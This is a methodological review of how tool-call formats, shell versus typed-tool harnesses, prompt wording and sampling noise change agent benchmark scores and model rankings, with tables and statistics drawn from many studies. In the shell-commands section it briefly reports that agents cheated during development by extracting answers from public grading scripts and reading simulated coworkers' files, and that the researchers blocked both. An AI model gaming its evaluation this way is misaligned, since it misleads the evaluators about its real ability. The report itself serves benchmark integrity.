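A model's family explains its success with code calls about as well as its generation does, although Patel and colleagues conclude that generation matters more. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two oldest OpenAI models in the study, scored much lower with code than with JSON, while the three GPT-5.6 models gained between 4.2 and 10.6 points. But GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, made the line-break error, which the older GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, avoided. All five Anthropic models did at least as well with code as with JSON, regardless of age. An evaluator should therefore test each model rather than infer how it will handle code calls from its release date.

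Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every required JSON call in tests of up to 70 calls, but its accuracy with JSON fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, its accuracy stayed at 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 JSON calls with no loss of accuracy. A benchmark that required JSON for such tasks would therefore lower Sonnet 5's score but not GPT-5.6 Sol's.

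The functions in Patel and colleagues' test only returned their own arguments, so no script had to work with a real result. Rai (2026) tested that harder case in *Beyond Plain MCP*, building a simulated company with 42 tools and giving 119 tasks to three open models. In the JSON condition, the model saw descriptions of all the tools. In the code condition, it searched for the functions it needed and wrote a script. Rai ran the code condition twice, first with handwritten notes on what each function returns, such as field names, and then without them.

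| Model | JSON calls | Code with notes | Code without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the notes, all three models scored higher with code than with JSON, although Gemma's gain is within the noise. Without them, Gemma and Nemotron fell about 20 points below their JSON scores, while Qwen hardly changed. This is the same problem as order["total"] in the shop example, and only some models cope without knowing the field names in advance. An evaluator who reported only that "all models used code calls" would leave out whether the models had the notes, which raised Nemotron's score by 39.5 points.

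The 119 tasks came from 21 templates, so they provide less evidence than 119 unrelated tasks would. The losses for Gemma and Nemotron remain significant after Rai accounts for this. The comparison between code and JSON is harder to interpret than the comparison with and without notes, because the code condition also let models search for tools instead of reading the whole list.

### Shell commands

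A shell can produce much larger gains than code calls, partly because it lets an agent do more. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five interfaces. It used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. Typed tools have fixed names and declared arguments. The scores include partial credit.

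| Interface | TheAgentCompany: Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools, called directly | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Typed tools, called from code | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Shell and saved tools written by the agent | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

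Averaged over the two models, the shell beat direct calls by 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% interval 20.6 to 29.0) and by 6.2 on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). The shell was also cheaper. For example, Opus 4.8 cost $0.37 per task on TheAgentCompany with the shell and $1.20 with typed tools.

These comparisons don't hold permissions fixed. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues built 60. These covered what they judged the tasks to need, but not everything an agent could reach through the shell. A different set of tools might have given a different gap. APEX-Agents came with its own typed tools, and the gap there was only a quarter as large, though the tasks were different too.

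The comparison between direct calls and code calls is a better test of form, because both interfaces allowed only the same typed tools. Code raised the average score by 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany and lowered it by 1.5 on APEX-Agents, where the interval includes zero. The gain on TheAgentCompany came entirely from Opus 4.8, whose score rose by 8.0 points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 0.2. So with permissions fixed, form had a small average effect, but it favored one model on one of the two benchmarks.

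The shell also gave agents new ways to cheat. During development, some agents extracted answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or read the files behind simulated coworkers instead of asking them. Mak and colleagues blocked both methods before the runs they report.

Adding typed tools to the shell made no detectable difference for these two frontier models, but it may matter more for weaker ones. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Nemotron-3 models, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each model had either a shell alone or a shell with typed tools for reading, searching and editing files. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the typed tools improved the scores of models that were weak at shell commands. Models that were good at shell commands worked effectively with the shell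 alone and cost much less to run.

The typed tools also blocked edits to files the model hadn't read, and checked Python code after each edit. Fan and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the whole interface rather than to the typed format itself. Either way, a terminal-only harness such as Terminus-2 may disadvantage models that are weak at shell commands.

### Faults that a stronger model can't overcome

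Sometimes the interface leaves out information that any model would need. Suppose an agent requests a refund for a customer and receives only a timeout. The agent can't tell whether the shop paid the refund and its reply was lost, or the request never arrived. Resending the request could pay the customer twice, and not resending it could leave the customer unpaid.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the problem formally. Let h and h′ be two histories of events, Γ(h) what the interface shows the agent after history h, and A(h) the set of safe next actions. The agent can't be sure of acting correctly if

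Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The first condition means that the two histories look the same to the agent, so it must choose its next action with the same probabilities in both. The second means that no action is safe in both. If the agent chooses an action in A(h) with probability p and one in A(h′) with probability q, then p + q can't exceed 1, so in at least one of the two situations it chooses a safe action no more than half the time. A stronger model may guess better which situation is more likely, but the same limit applies to it.

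The argument depends on the agent having no safe way to find out more. If it could look up the customer's refunds, the lookup would be safe in both cases, and the second condition would not hold. A designer can add such a lookup or make repeated requests harmless, for instance by giving each refund an ID so that the shop ignores a second request with the same ID.

Wang tested both kinds of remedy in AFT-Bench, which injects faults while keeping the model and task fixed. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When an interruption stopped a tool, all three models recovered every time if the interface let them resume the operation, and never if it didn't. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the weaker interface removed the means of recovery. Protection against repeated actions cut duplicates by 56.9 points on average.

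A third remedy helped some models much more than others. Wang made some tools report success or failure falsely, then gave the agent a way to check the real outcome. The check reduced incorrect final claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT, which already avoided such claims by reporting its results cautiously.

These faults can distort a comparison in opposite directions. If a lost reply makes every model fail, the task can't show which model is better. If a misleading reply makes only the less cautious models fail, it widens the gap between them and the rest. Wang caused the faults deliberately, so the results don't show how often they occur in ordinary benchmarks.

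### Reporting the better of two modes

Changing the interface can reverse the ranking of two models. The table shows the first model's lead over the second in percentage points, calculated from the studies above. It includes only pairs whose order reverses, so it doesn't show how common reversals are.

| Models | JSON | Text | Code | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 over GPT-5 | −7.5 | +2.5 | | |
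| GPT-5.6 Terra over GPT-4o | −8.4 | | +29.1 | |
| Qwen3.8-27B over Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −0.9 | | +10.1 with notes, +31.1 without | |
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5 (TheAgentCompany) | −0.4 | | +7.8 | +2.3 |

The leads of less than a point are effectively ties, but the 37.5-point swing between GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4o is too large to count as one. Much of that swing comes from GPT-4o's misplaced line breaks.

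Sassella and colleagues dealt with this problem by reporting each model's score in its better mode, which prevents one unsuitable format or faulty parser from giving a capable model a low score. Applied to Patel and colleagues' data, this method would use GPT-4o's JSON score of 81.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra's code score of 84.1%. The resulting gap of 2.2 points probably reflects the difference in their abilities better than either gap in the table.

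However, taking the better score also raises the results. Across Patel and colleagues' 14 models, the average of the better scores is 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for JSON and 77.0% for code. Some of that increase reflects real differences in which format suits which model, but some may be luck. Suppose a model is equally good in both modes, and each measured score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the higher score will on average exceed the true one by

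σ × √((1 − ρ) / π)

Reporting the better of a model's scores from two tool-interface modes inflates its result, because the higher score is partly due to chance. For a model that solves about half of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the two modes work equally well and their errors are independent, the average inflation is about 2.8 points. Using the same tasks in both modes usually makes the errors correlated, which reduces the inflation. BFCL is much larger, and with Sassella and colleagues' overall standard error of about 0.7 points, the inflation is at most about 0.4 points. The inflation grows with the number of modes an evaluator tries, and picking the best harness for each model inflates scores in the same way.

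The practice also favours models that get more attempts. In Sassella and colleagues' evaluation, models without native calling, such as Minerva-7B, had only one mode and so only one chance to score well by luck.

An evaluator could inflate the result further by choosing a mode separately for each part of the benchmark. GPT-5 nano scored 64.4% overall in native mode, and would score 67.3% if its better mode were used for each of the four parts. To get that performance, a user would have to know the kind of task in advance and switch modes accordingly.

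A safer method is to try the same number of modes for every model on a separate set of practice tasks, choose a mode for each model from those results, and then run the benchmark once in that mode. An evaluator who has already run both modes on the full benchmark can publish both scores for every model, so that readers can see how much the mode affects the results.

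## Can the wording of a prompt change which model scores higher?

Rephrasing the instructions can change which of two models scores higher, even when the tools, tasks and scoring stay the same. This is most likely when the models have similar scores. Giving the models tools can also increase the chance, because a new wording may lead one model to stop calling its tools while the other keeps using them.

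### Formatting, paraphrase and answer extraction

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as capital letters, colons and line breaks in the prompts for 53 classification tasks. Accuracy varied between equivalent formats by a median of 7.5 points, and by 76 points in the most extreme case, which involved Llama 2 13B. Larger models were also sensitive to format. When either the 13B or the 70B version of Llama 2 led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points in another.

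Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded whole instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. In a task that asked for a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-Large, an older Google model with 780 million parameters, by 28 points. It raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL by 46 points.

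Experiments like these may exaggerate how much the models' answers changed. Many of them compared the probabilities a model gave to the option letters, or searched its reply for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form was marked wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge the written answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using the judge cut the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to 0.5. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template puts the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

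Better scoring removed less of the effect on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People who checked a sample of Gemma 2's GPQA answers reached the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions. For the rest, the template affected whether the answer was right, though such changes can cancel out in an average score.

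The wording of a judge model's prompt can also change the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that with five paraphrases of a judging prompt, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third out of four models on one question-answering test. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), 12 judging prompts produced mostly the same order of six models, and the models that swapped places were in the middle. A careful rule-based scorer can avoid this problem where answers have a standard form. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues' program recognised equivalent expressions and ranked the models as consistently as the judge did.

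Newer models are still sensitive to small changes in the prompt. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change, such as a typo or extra line breaks, altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. The order of six models is easy to alter, because they form 15 pairs and only one close pair has to swap places.

Many agent benchmarks check the outcome with tests, so their scores depend less on how a program extracts the final answer. But an agent must also decide whether to call a tool, and the wording of the prompt can affect that decision.

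### Separating the decision to call from the answer

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on whether prompt wording changes which model scores higher, in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters in five domains: molecules, graphs (networks of linked points), written music, financial tables and mathematics. Each domain had 336 to 504 questions and five wordings of the instruction. For example, one molecule wording ended with "Answer with the letter of the correct option only" and another with "Respond with only the option letter". A fixed description of the tools came before the instruction, and none of the wordings mentioned tools.

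They ran the same questions under several conditions:

- Immediate answer: the model answers without writing anything first.
- Reasoning: the model writes freely before answering, but has no tools.
- Tools: the model can make up to six text tool calls before answering.
- Supplied report: the harness prints the tool's result in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to call anything.
- Empty tools: the model can call tools, but they all reply "no information".

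One question asked for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. Under four of the five prompt wordings, Qwen3-8B called the right tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it counted the atoms in prose, ran out of tokens before making a call, and answered incorrectly. When the harness printed the tool's result in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings. This supplied report shows that the wording affected whether the model obtained the information, but the model could use it under every wording.

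To measure how stable a comparison is, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use the pairwise wording spread. For models a and b, let D(w) be the difference in their accuracy under wording w:

D(w) = acc_a(w) − acc_b(w)

The spread is the range of that difference across the wordings:

S = max D(w) − min D(w)

If a new wording lowers both models' accuracy by 10 points, the difference between their scores, D, stays the same, so the spread of D across wordings doesn't grow. If model a leads by 8 points under one wording and trails by 6 under another, the spread is at least 14 points.

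### How call frequency moves accuracy

Let c be a model's call frequency (the share of attempts with at least one call), a₁ its accuracy on those attempts and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

acc = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls a tool and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it calls a tool in 99% of attempts under one prompt wording, its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.48, or 97.5%. If another wording lowers that rate to 56%, its accuracy falls to 76.9%, a loss of about 21 points. A rival that scores 90% under both wordings would trail by 7.5 points under the first and lead by 13 under the second.

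The formula is exact, but it doesn't show that an extra call would raise the chance of success by 48 points. The attempts with and without a call involve different questions, and a model may skip the tool on questions that are easier or harder than average.

### Tools often made comparisons less stable

Tools widened the spread of many pairs compared with reasoning alone, although Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that tools would halve the spread of every pair. The table counts each pair of models once for every way of writing the input, such as a molecule's chemical name or its structural code.

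| Domain | Comparisons | Wider spread with tools | Narrower | Median change in spread | Share of movement linked to call frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 60 | 37 | 2 | +12 points | 94% |
| Graphs | 45 | 12 | 0 | +3 points | 75% |
| Music | 45 | 17 | 0 | +6 points | 57% |
| Tables | 45 | 15 | 0 | +8 points | 6% |
| Mathematics | 15 | 5 | 0 | +4 points | 7% |

These comparisons aren't independent, because one unstable model can make every pair that includes it unstable. All five wider pairs in mathematics include Qwen3-30B-A3B, and every wider pair on graphs includes Llama-3.1-8B. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski treat the counts as exploratory.

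On the molecule questions, the tools gave the answer directly, and a model that called one was right at least 97% of the time. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the model called a tool. The median spread was 17 points with tools and 2 points with the supplied report. None of the 150 comparisons across molecules, graphs and music showed a detectably wider spread with the supplied report than with immediate answers.

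How often the models called tools explains little in the table and mathematics tasks, where the tools returned only intermediate values such as one row of a table. The prompt's wording could still affect which questions a model called tools for, what arguments it wrote and when it stopped. The loop itself also caused problems, since empty tools widened the spread in 32 of 45 table comparisons, more than working tools did, and four models often kept calling them until they reached the limit.

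Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count a ranking reversal when a model leads another by more than 5 points under one wording and trails it by more than 5 under another. With tools, 4 of the 15 model pairs reversed in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. No pair reversed with reasoning alone. But on average, a model chosen on the basis of one wording scored only slightly below the best available model under the other wordings, by 3 points in music and less than 1 point elsewhere.

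### Changing the calls without changing the questions

If call frequency causes the instability in molecules, a change that makes every model call its tools should remove that instability. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested several changes on three models. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each model's call frequency varied across the five wordings. The last column counts the comparisons in which the spread was wider than with immediate answers.

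| Set-up | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text calls | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Same ending for every wording | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| First answer without a call refused | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| Half of the tool results wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |

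The second tool description raised every model's average call frequency to at least 94%, and the extra sensitivity disappeared. Wrong tool results also removed it, but for a different reason. The models still called the tool at different rates, but each call was much less useful, so a₁ − a₀ shrank and changes in c had little effect on the score. Both results fit the formula. The third description shows that rewriting the tool instructions doesn't reliably help.

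With native tool calling, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called a tool in every attempt in the molecules domain, and the number of comparisons with a wider spread fell from 10 of 12 to none. It also fell from 6 of 9 to none in music and from 4 of 9 to 1 in graphs.

The results were worse where tools returned intermediate values. Compared with reasoning alone, native calls widened the spread in 4 of 9 table comparisons, and text calls widened it in 6. In mathematics, native calls widened the spread in 2 of 3 comparisons, and text calls in none. Qwen3-8B's call frequency in mathematics ranged from 24% to 84% across wordings with native calls, but varied by only 9 percentage points with text calls.

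### Model size and the wording of the answer format

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested Qwen3 models of several sizes and an older, larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, with text calls. The table shows how much each model's call frequency varied across the five wordings, in percentage points.

| Model | Molecules | Graphs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 10 | 34 |
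| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97 | 99 | 98 |

Within Qwen3, the models from 14B upwards were much steadier across prompt wordings, though size may not be the reason. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4B model, and comes from a later release than the others. In mathematics, its accuracy with tools still varied by 36 points across wordings.

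The 72B model's instability came from the phrase "Respond with only the option letter". It called a tool in at most 3% of attempts when the prompt ended with that phrase, compared with 61% to 100% under the other four wordings. When all five wordings ended with the same neutral sentence, it called a tool every time. The model may have been following the instruction to give only a letter. If so, an evaluator who meant that instruction to apply only to the final answer would record a tool-use failure that the prompt had caused.

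The same change reduced the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's call frequency on graphs from 69 points to 9, but barely reduced it for Qwen3-8B or Phi-4. For those two, call frequency depended on how the rest of the wording combined with the tool description.

These results come from models that are small by current standards and ran without a thinking mode. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, how often it called tools on the molecule questions fell from 84% to 12%, so the pattern may be quite different for reasoning models. Five wordings are also too few to predict the effect of a new one. When the analysis allowed for the choice of wordings as well as questions, only 6 of the 37 wider molecule comparisons remained clearly wider.

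There is less evidence on coding agents. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) tested 12 prompting strategies. Success rates ranged from 4% to 10%, and the default prompt tied for the highest. Each task counted for two percentage points, so the best and worst prompts differed by only three tasks. One agent scored 6%, 8% and 6% in three runs with the same setup.

### A system prompt that raised a score by 14.5 points

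An early difference has more time to grow in a longer conversation. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports BFCL scores for five Qwen and Llama models, each run with ten random seeds. Single-turn scores were largely stable, while multi-turn scores varied by up to about 3 points.

An edit to BFCL's default system prompt had a much larger effect. The new version told the model to stop once it had completed the request, ask for missing details, check each tool's requirements, split up complex requests and retry after errors. It raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score from 22.7% to 37.2%, averaged over three seeds, but raised its single-turn score only from 83.9% to 84.8%.

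The edit, which Liu and colleagues call small, increased the average input from 228 tokens to 448. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, since repeating the default prompt twice gave 23.6%. A version with only the first two of the four new instructions reached 36.0%.

The new prompt also changed the call format. The default prompt specifies Python-style calls in square brackets and forbids any other text. The new one specifies JSON inside tool-call tags, the format Qwen3 uses, so some of the 14.5 points may come from a more familiar format rather than from better advice. Liu and colleagues don't say which format the two-instruction version used.

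This edit would also change the model's rank. Liu and colleagues list Grok 4 at 33.9% and GPT-4.1 at 38.9%, both from the official leaderboard. Qwen3-4B scores 11 points below Grok 4 with the default prompt and 3 points above it with the edited one, but Grok 4 was never given the edited prompt. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen3-4B to 39.4%, above GPT-4.1. The training added only 2.2 of the 16.7 points gained since the default prompt, and the prompt edit added the rest.

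### Can one template be neutral?

A prompt template may suit some models better than others, even if the evaluator didn't choose it to favour any of them. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, no wording was consistently bad for tool use. They ranked the five wordings for each model by how often it called tools, and agreement between the six rankings was at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

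Even a sentence about procedure can change a model's behavior. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool's answer conflicts with what they learned in training. The prompt told Llama-3.1-8B that it could not call the tool again. Removing that sentence made the model 9.3 points less likely to follow a correct tool result, although the sentence contained no information about the tool's reliability.

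No template affects every model equally. An evaluator can still make a comparison fairer by using one template and limiting the conclusions to that template, averaging scores over several wordings, or putting equal effort into tuning a template for each model.

### One fixed template

Using a single template requires the fewest runs and is the easiest to reproduce. It is good enough when the gap between two models' scores is much larger than any plausible effect of wording. If the scores are close, the result only shows which model does better with that template.

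Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that evaluators should avoid phrases such as "only the option letter" that might discourage tool calls, and should check how often each model calls tools before trusting the scores. Where possible, evaluators can also run the models with the tool's result printed in the prompt, which can show whether a gap in scores comes from failing to obtain information or failing to use it.

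### Several wordings, averaged

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend average performance over many paraphrases as the standard measure for developers presenting a new model. Averaging makes a lucky or unlucky phrasing matter less. If wording moves the difference between two models by a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator draws K wordings at random, the standard deviation of the average difference due to wording is

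σ / √K

If σ is 8 points, averaging over five wordings reduces the standard error to about 3.6 points. Five near-copies of the same sentence would reduce it less, because they are likely to affect scores in similar ways.

An evaluator can average over five wordings without running every task with each one. For OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase for each question. An evaluator with 500 tasks could similarly assign 100 to each of five wordings and use the same assignment for every model. This gives a poor estimate of any single wording's effect, because each wording covers only 100 tasks.

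Averaging a model's scores across prompt wordings can also penalise it for wordings that nobody would use in practice. On one rhyming task, Vicuna-13B scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged only 15% across instructions. The average is useful for judging a public chatbot, because users phrase their requests in many ways. The 74% matters more to a company that will write one prompt and keep it, provided the prompt scores about as well on new questions.

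### A template tuned for each model

Alternatively, each model can have its own prompt, tuned by the same procedure. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced a framework for optimising prompts automatically, proposes comparing models on a task with a stated program and optimisation strategy. Each score then reflects both the model and the tuning procedure. The same approach can extend to the whole harness.

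*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard prompt with four alternatives, using six models and seven question-answering benchmarks that didn't involve tools. Two of the alternatives came from optimisers that chose examples or instructions using separate training data. When each model was given its best prompt instead of the standard one, the model rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points on average, Llama 3.3 70B gained 7.0, and o3 Mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.3.

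Asking Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B to reason first narrowed the gap between them from 9.4 points to 5.0, and tuning the prompts narrowed it further to 3.8. Across all six models, asking for reasoning first raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the prompt optimisers then raised it only to 66.3%. One optimiser lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 64.7% to 56.5%, so the same tuning procedure can help one model and harm another.

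Tuning the prompt can raise scores much more in multi-turn tasks. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models play 2,000 practice games per task, then added the lessons the models drew to their prompts. Over five text games, GPT-4o-mini's win rate rose from 25.1% to 49.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 20.9% to 44.3%. The gains were almost equal, so GPT-4o-mini stayed ahead. This method adds strategy to the prompt as well as better wording, and a score after such tuning partly measures how well the model learns from practice.

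Tuning the prompt for only some models can make a comparison worse than tuning it for none. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. When one model received its best prompt and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Developers can create this advantage unintentionally if they refine a prompt while working on their own model, then run rival models with that prompt or a default one.

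Equal effort is hard to define, however. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) gives each optimiser it compares the same limit on completed task evaluations, but one may overshoot the limit and another may stop early. The limit also doesn't count some calls to the model that proposes new prompts. A small budget may also improve scores only slightly. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), two established optimisers with 250 calls each raised Gemma-4-31B's average over seven tests from 65.6% to 67.1% and 67.6%.

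A prompt search can also pick a different prompt each time it is run. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that prompt rankings still varied with the random seed when each prompt was tested on 200 examples. Running 200 agent tasks per prompt would be expensive, so an evaluator who tunes prompts on fewer tasks should repeat the search and report how much the final scores differ.

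For a general comparison of model sizes, averaging scores over several wordings is the best default. It needs no prompt search, and the result reflects a small model's sensitivity to phrasing. Tuned prompts suit a team choosing a model for one product, because that team will tune its prompt anyway. The two methods can give different gaps between a large and a small model, because the average includes the small model's failures under awkward wordings, which tuning lets it avoid.

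## How much of a score comes from the harness, and how much from chance?

Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. But scores also differ by chance, because a benchmark has a limited number of tasks and a model's behavior varies between runs. To separate these influences, an evaluator needs a factorial comparison, which runs several models in each of several harnesses.

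### Splitting a grid of scores

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps per task. Their minimal harness adds every past step to the prompt and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved harness condenses this history, simplifies the tool descriptions and retries some failed calls. The full one also checks the model's work at each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. The table's scores are percentages, each averaged over two runs.

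| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The variance of the nine scores splits exactly into three parts:

- The model part is the variance of the three row averages, which is 0.56 squared points.
- The harness part is the variance of the three column averages, which is 16.67.
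- The interaction part measures how far each score departs from what its row and column would predict. It is 1.81.

For example, GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above the overall average, and scores in the full harness average 5.1 points above it. If the two effects added up, GLM-5.1 would score 63.2% in the full harness. It scores 65.5%, so this cell has a residual of 2.3 points. The interaction part is the average of the nine squared residuals.

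The harness therefore accounts for 88% of the variance in this grid, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid with a different figure, a ratio of 7.8 between harness variance and model variance. They calculate the variance across harnesses separately for each model and average the three results, which gives 18.48. They then calculate the variance across models separately for each harness and average those, which gives 2.37. Both averages include the interaction:

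18.48 = 16.67 + 1.81

2.37 = 0.56 + 1.81

The interaction makes up three quarters of the second figure. Leaving it out of both figures would raise the ratio from 7.8 to about 30, so including it makes the harness look less dominant. Neither ratio is very informative, though, because the model variance is so close to zero that a small change in it would change the ratio greatly.

### Close models and contrasting harnesses

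The result depends heavily on which models and harnesses were in the grid. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6, 45.3 and 45.4). They chose harnesses that differ in the features they expected to matter, and the minimal one has almost no means of recovering from errors. They restrict their claim to models of comparable ability and don't present 7.8 as a universal figure.

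Adding a fourth model that scored 30 points below the average of the other three in every harness would have raised the model part from 0.56 to about 169 and left the harness part at 16.67. Their ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.1. Removing the minimal harness from the real grid cuts the harness part from 16.67 to 6.67.

A variance share depends on which models and harnesses were compared, so it can't show whether harnesses matter more than models in general. The harness effect in points is easier to apply to other cases. Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other two models.

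### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose two models attempt the same n tasks. Score each task +1 if only the first model solves it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of these values is the gap between the models, d. If q is the share of tasks on which the models disagree, the standard error of the gap is

√((q − d²) / n) ≈ √(q / n)

With q = 0.2 and n = 100, the standard error is 4.5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 8.8 points on either side of the measured gap. Treating the two scores as coming from different tasks would give a standard error of about 7 points for models that solve 58%, so comparing the models task by task is well worth the effort.

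The largest gap between models in Zhang and colleagues' grid is 5.0 points, well below 8.8. If three equally good models disagreed with one another on 20% of tasks, chance alone would give their scores in one harness an average variance of about 6.7 squared points, compared with 2.37 in the grid. A disagreement rate of only 7% would be enough to produce the 2.37. The grid therefore gives no good evidence that the three models differ in ability.

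The evidence for a harness effect is stronger. Scores rose by an average of 10 points from the minimal to the full harness, with a standard error of at most 4.5 points at the same disagreement rate. All three models improved at both steps.

Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, each of two models on two harnesses. The table shows the first model's lead in points.

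| Models | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 over GPT-5.4 | −2.5 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| GLM-5.1 over Kimi K2.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 over Kimi K2.6 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +3.0 |

Three of the six reversals involve a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. No reversal has both leads above 2.5 points. Six is the highest count possible, since any two models can switch order in at most two of the three pairs of harnesses. However, ordering the models at random in each harness would produce six reversals 47% of the time.

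A 3-point gap is the kind that leaderboards often display. With q = 0.2, it takes about 850 tasks for such a gap to clear its own 95% interval:

n = q × (1.96 / d)² = 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 850

Even then, an evaluator comparing two models that truly differ by 3 points would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,700 tasks, more than three times the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

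When comparing two models, the number of tasks that only one of them solves matters more than the total number of tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail add to the cost without helping to tell the models apart. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the ranking of agents.

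### More runs or more tasks?

Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. Let T be the variance across tasks in the true difference between two models, and R the extra variance from the randomness of a single attempt. With k runs of each task, the standard error of the gap is

√((T + R/k) / n)

More runs shrink R/k but leave T untouched, while more tasks shrink both. Suppose T and R are each 0.1. An evaluator who can afford 500 attempts per model could then choose between these designs:

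| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each (100 attempts) | 4.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 3.5 points |
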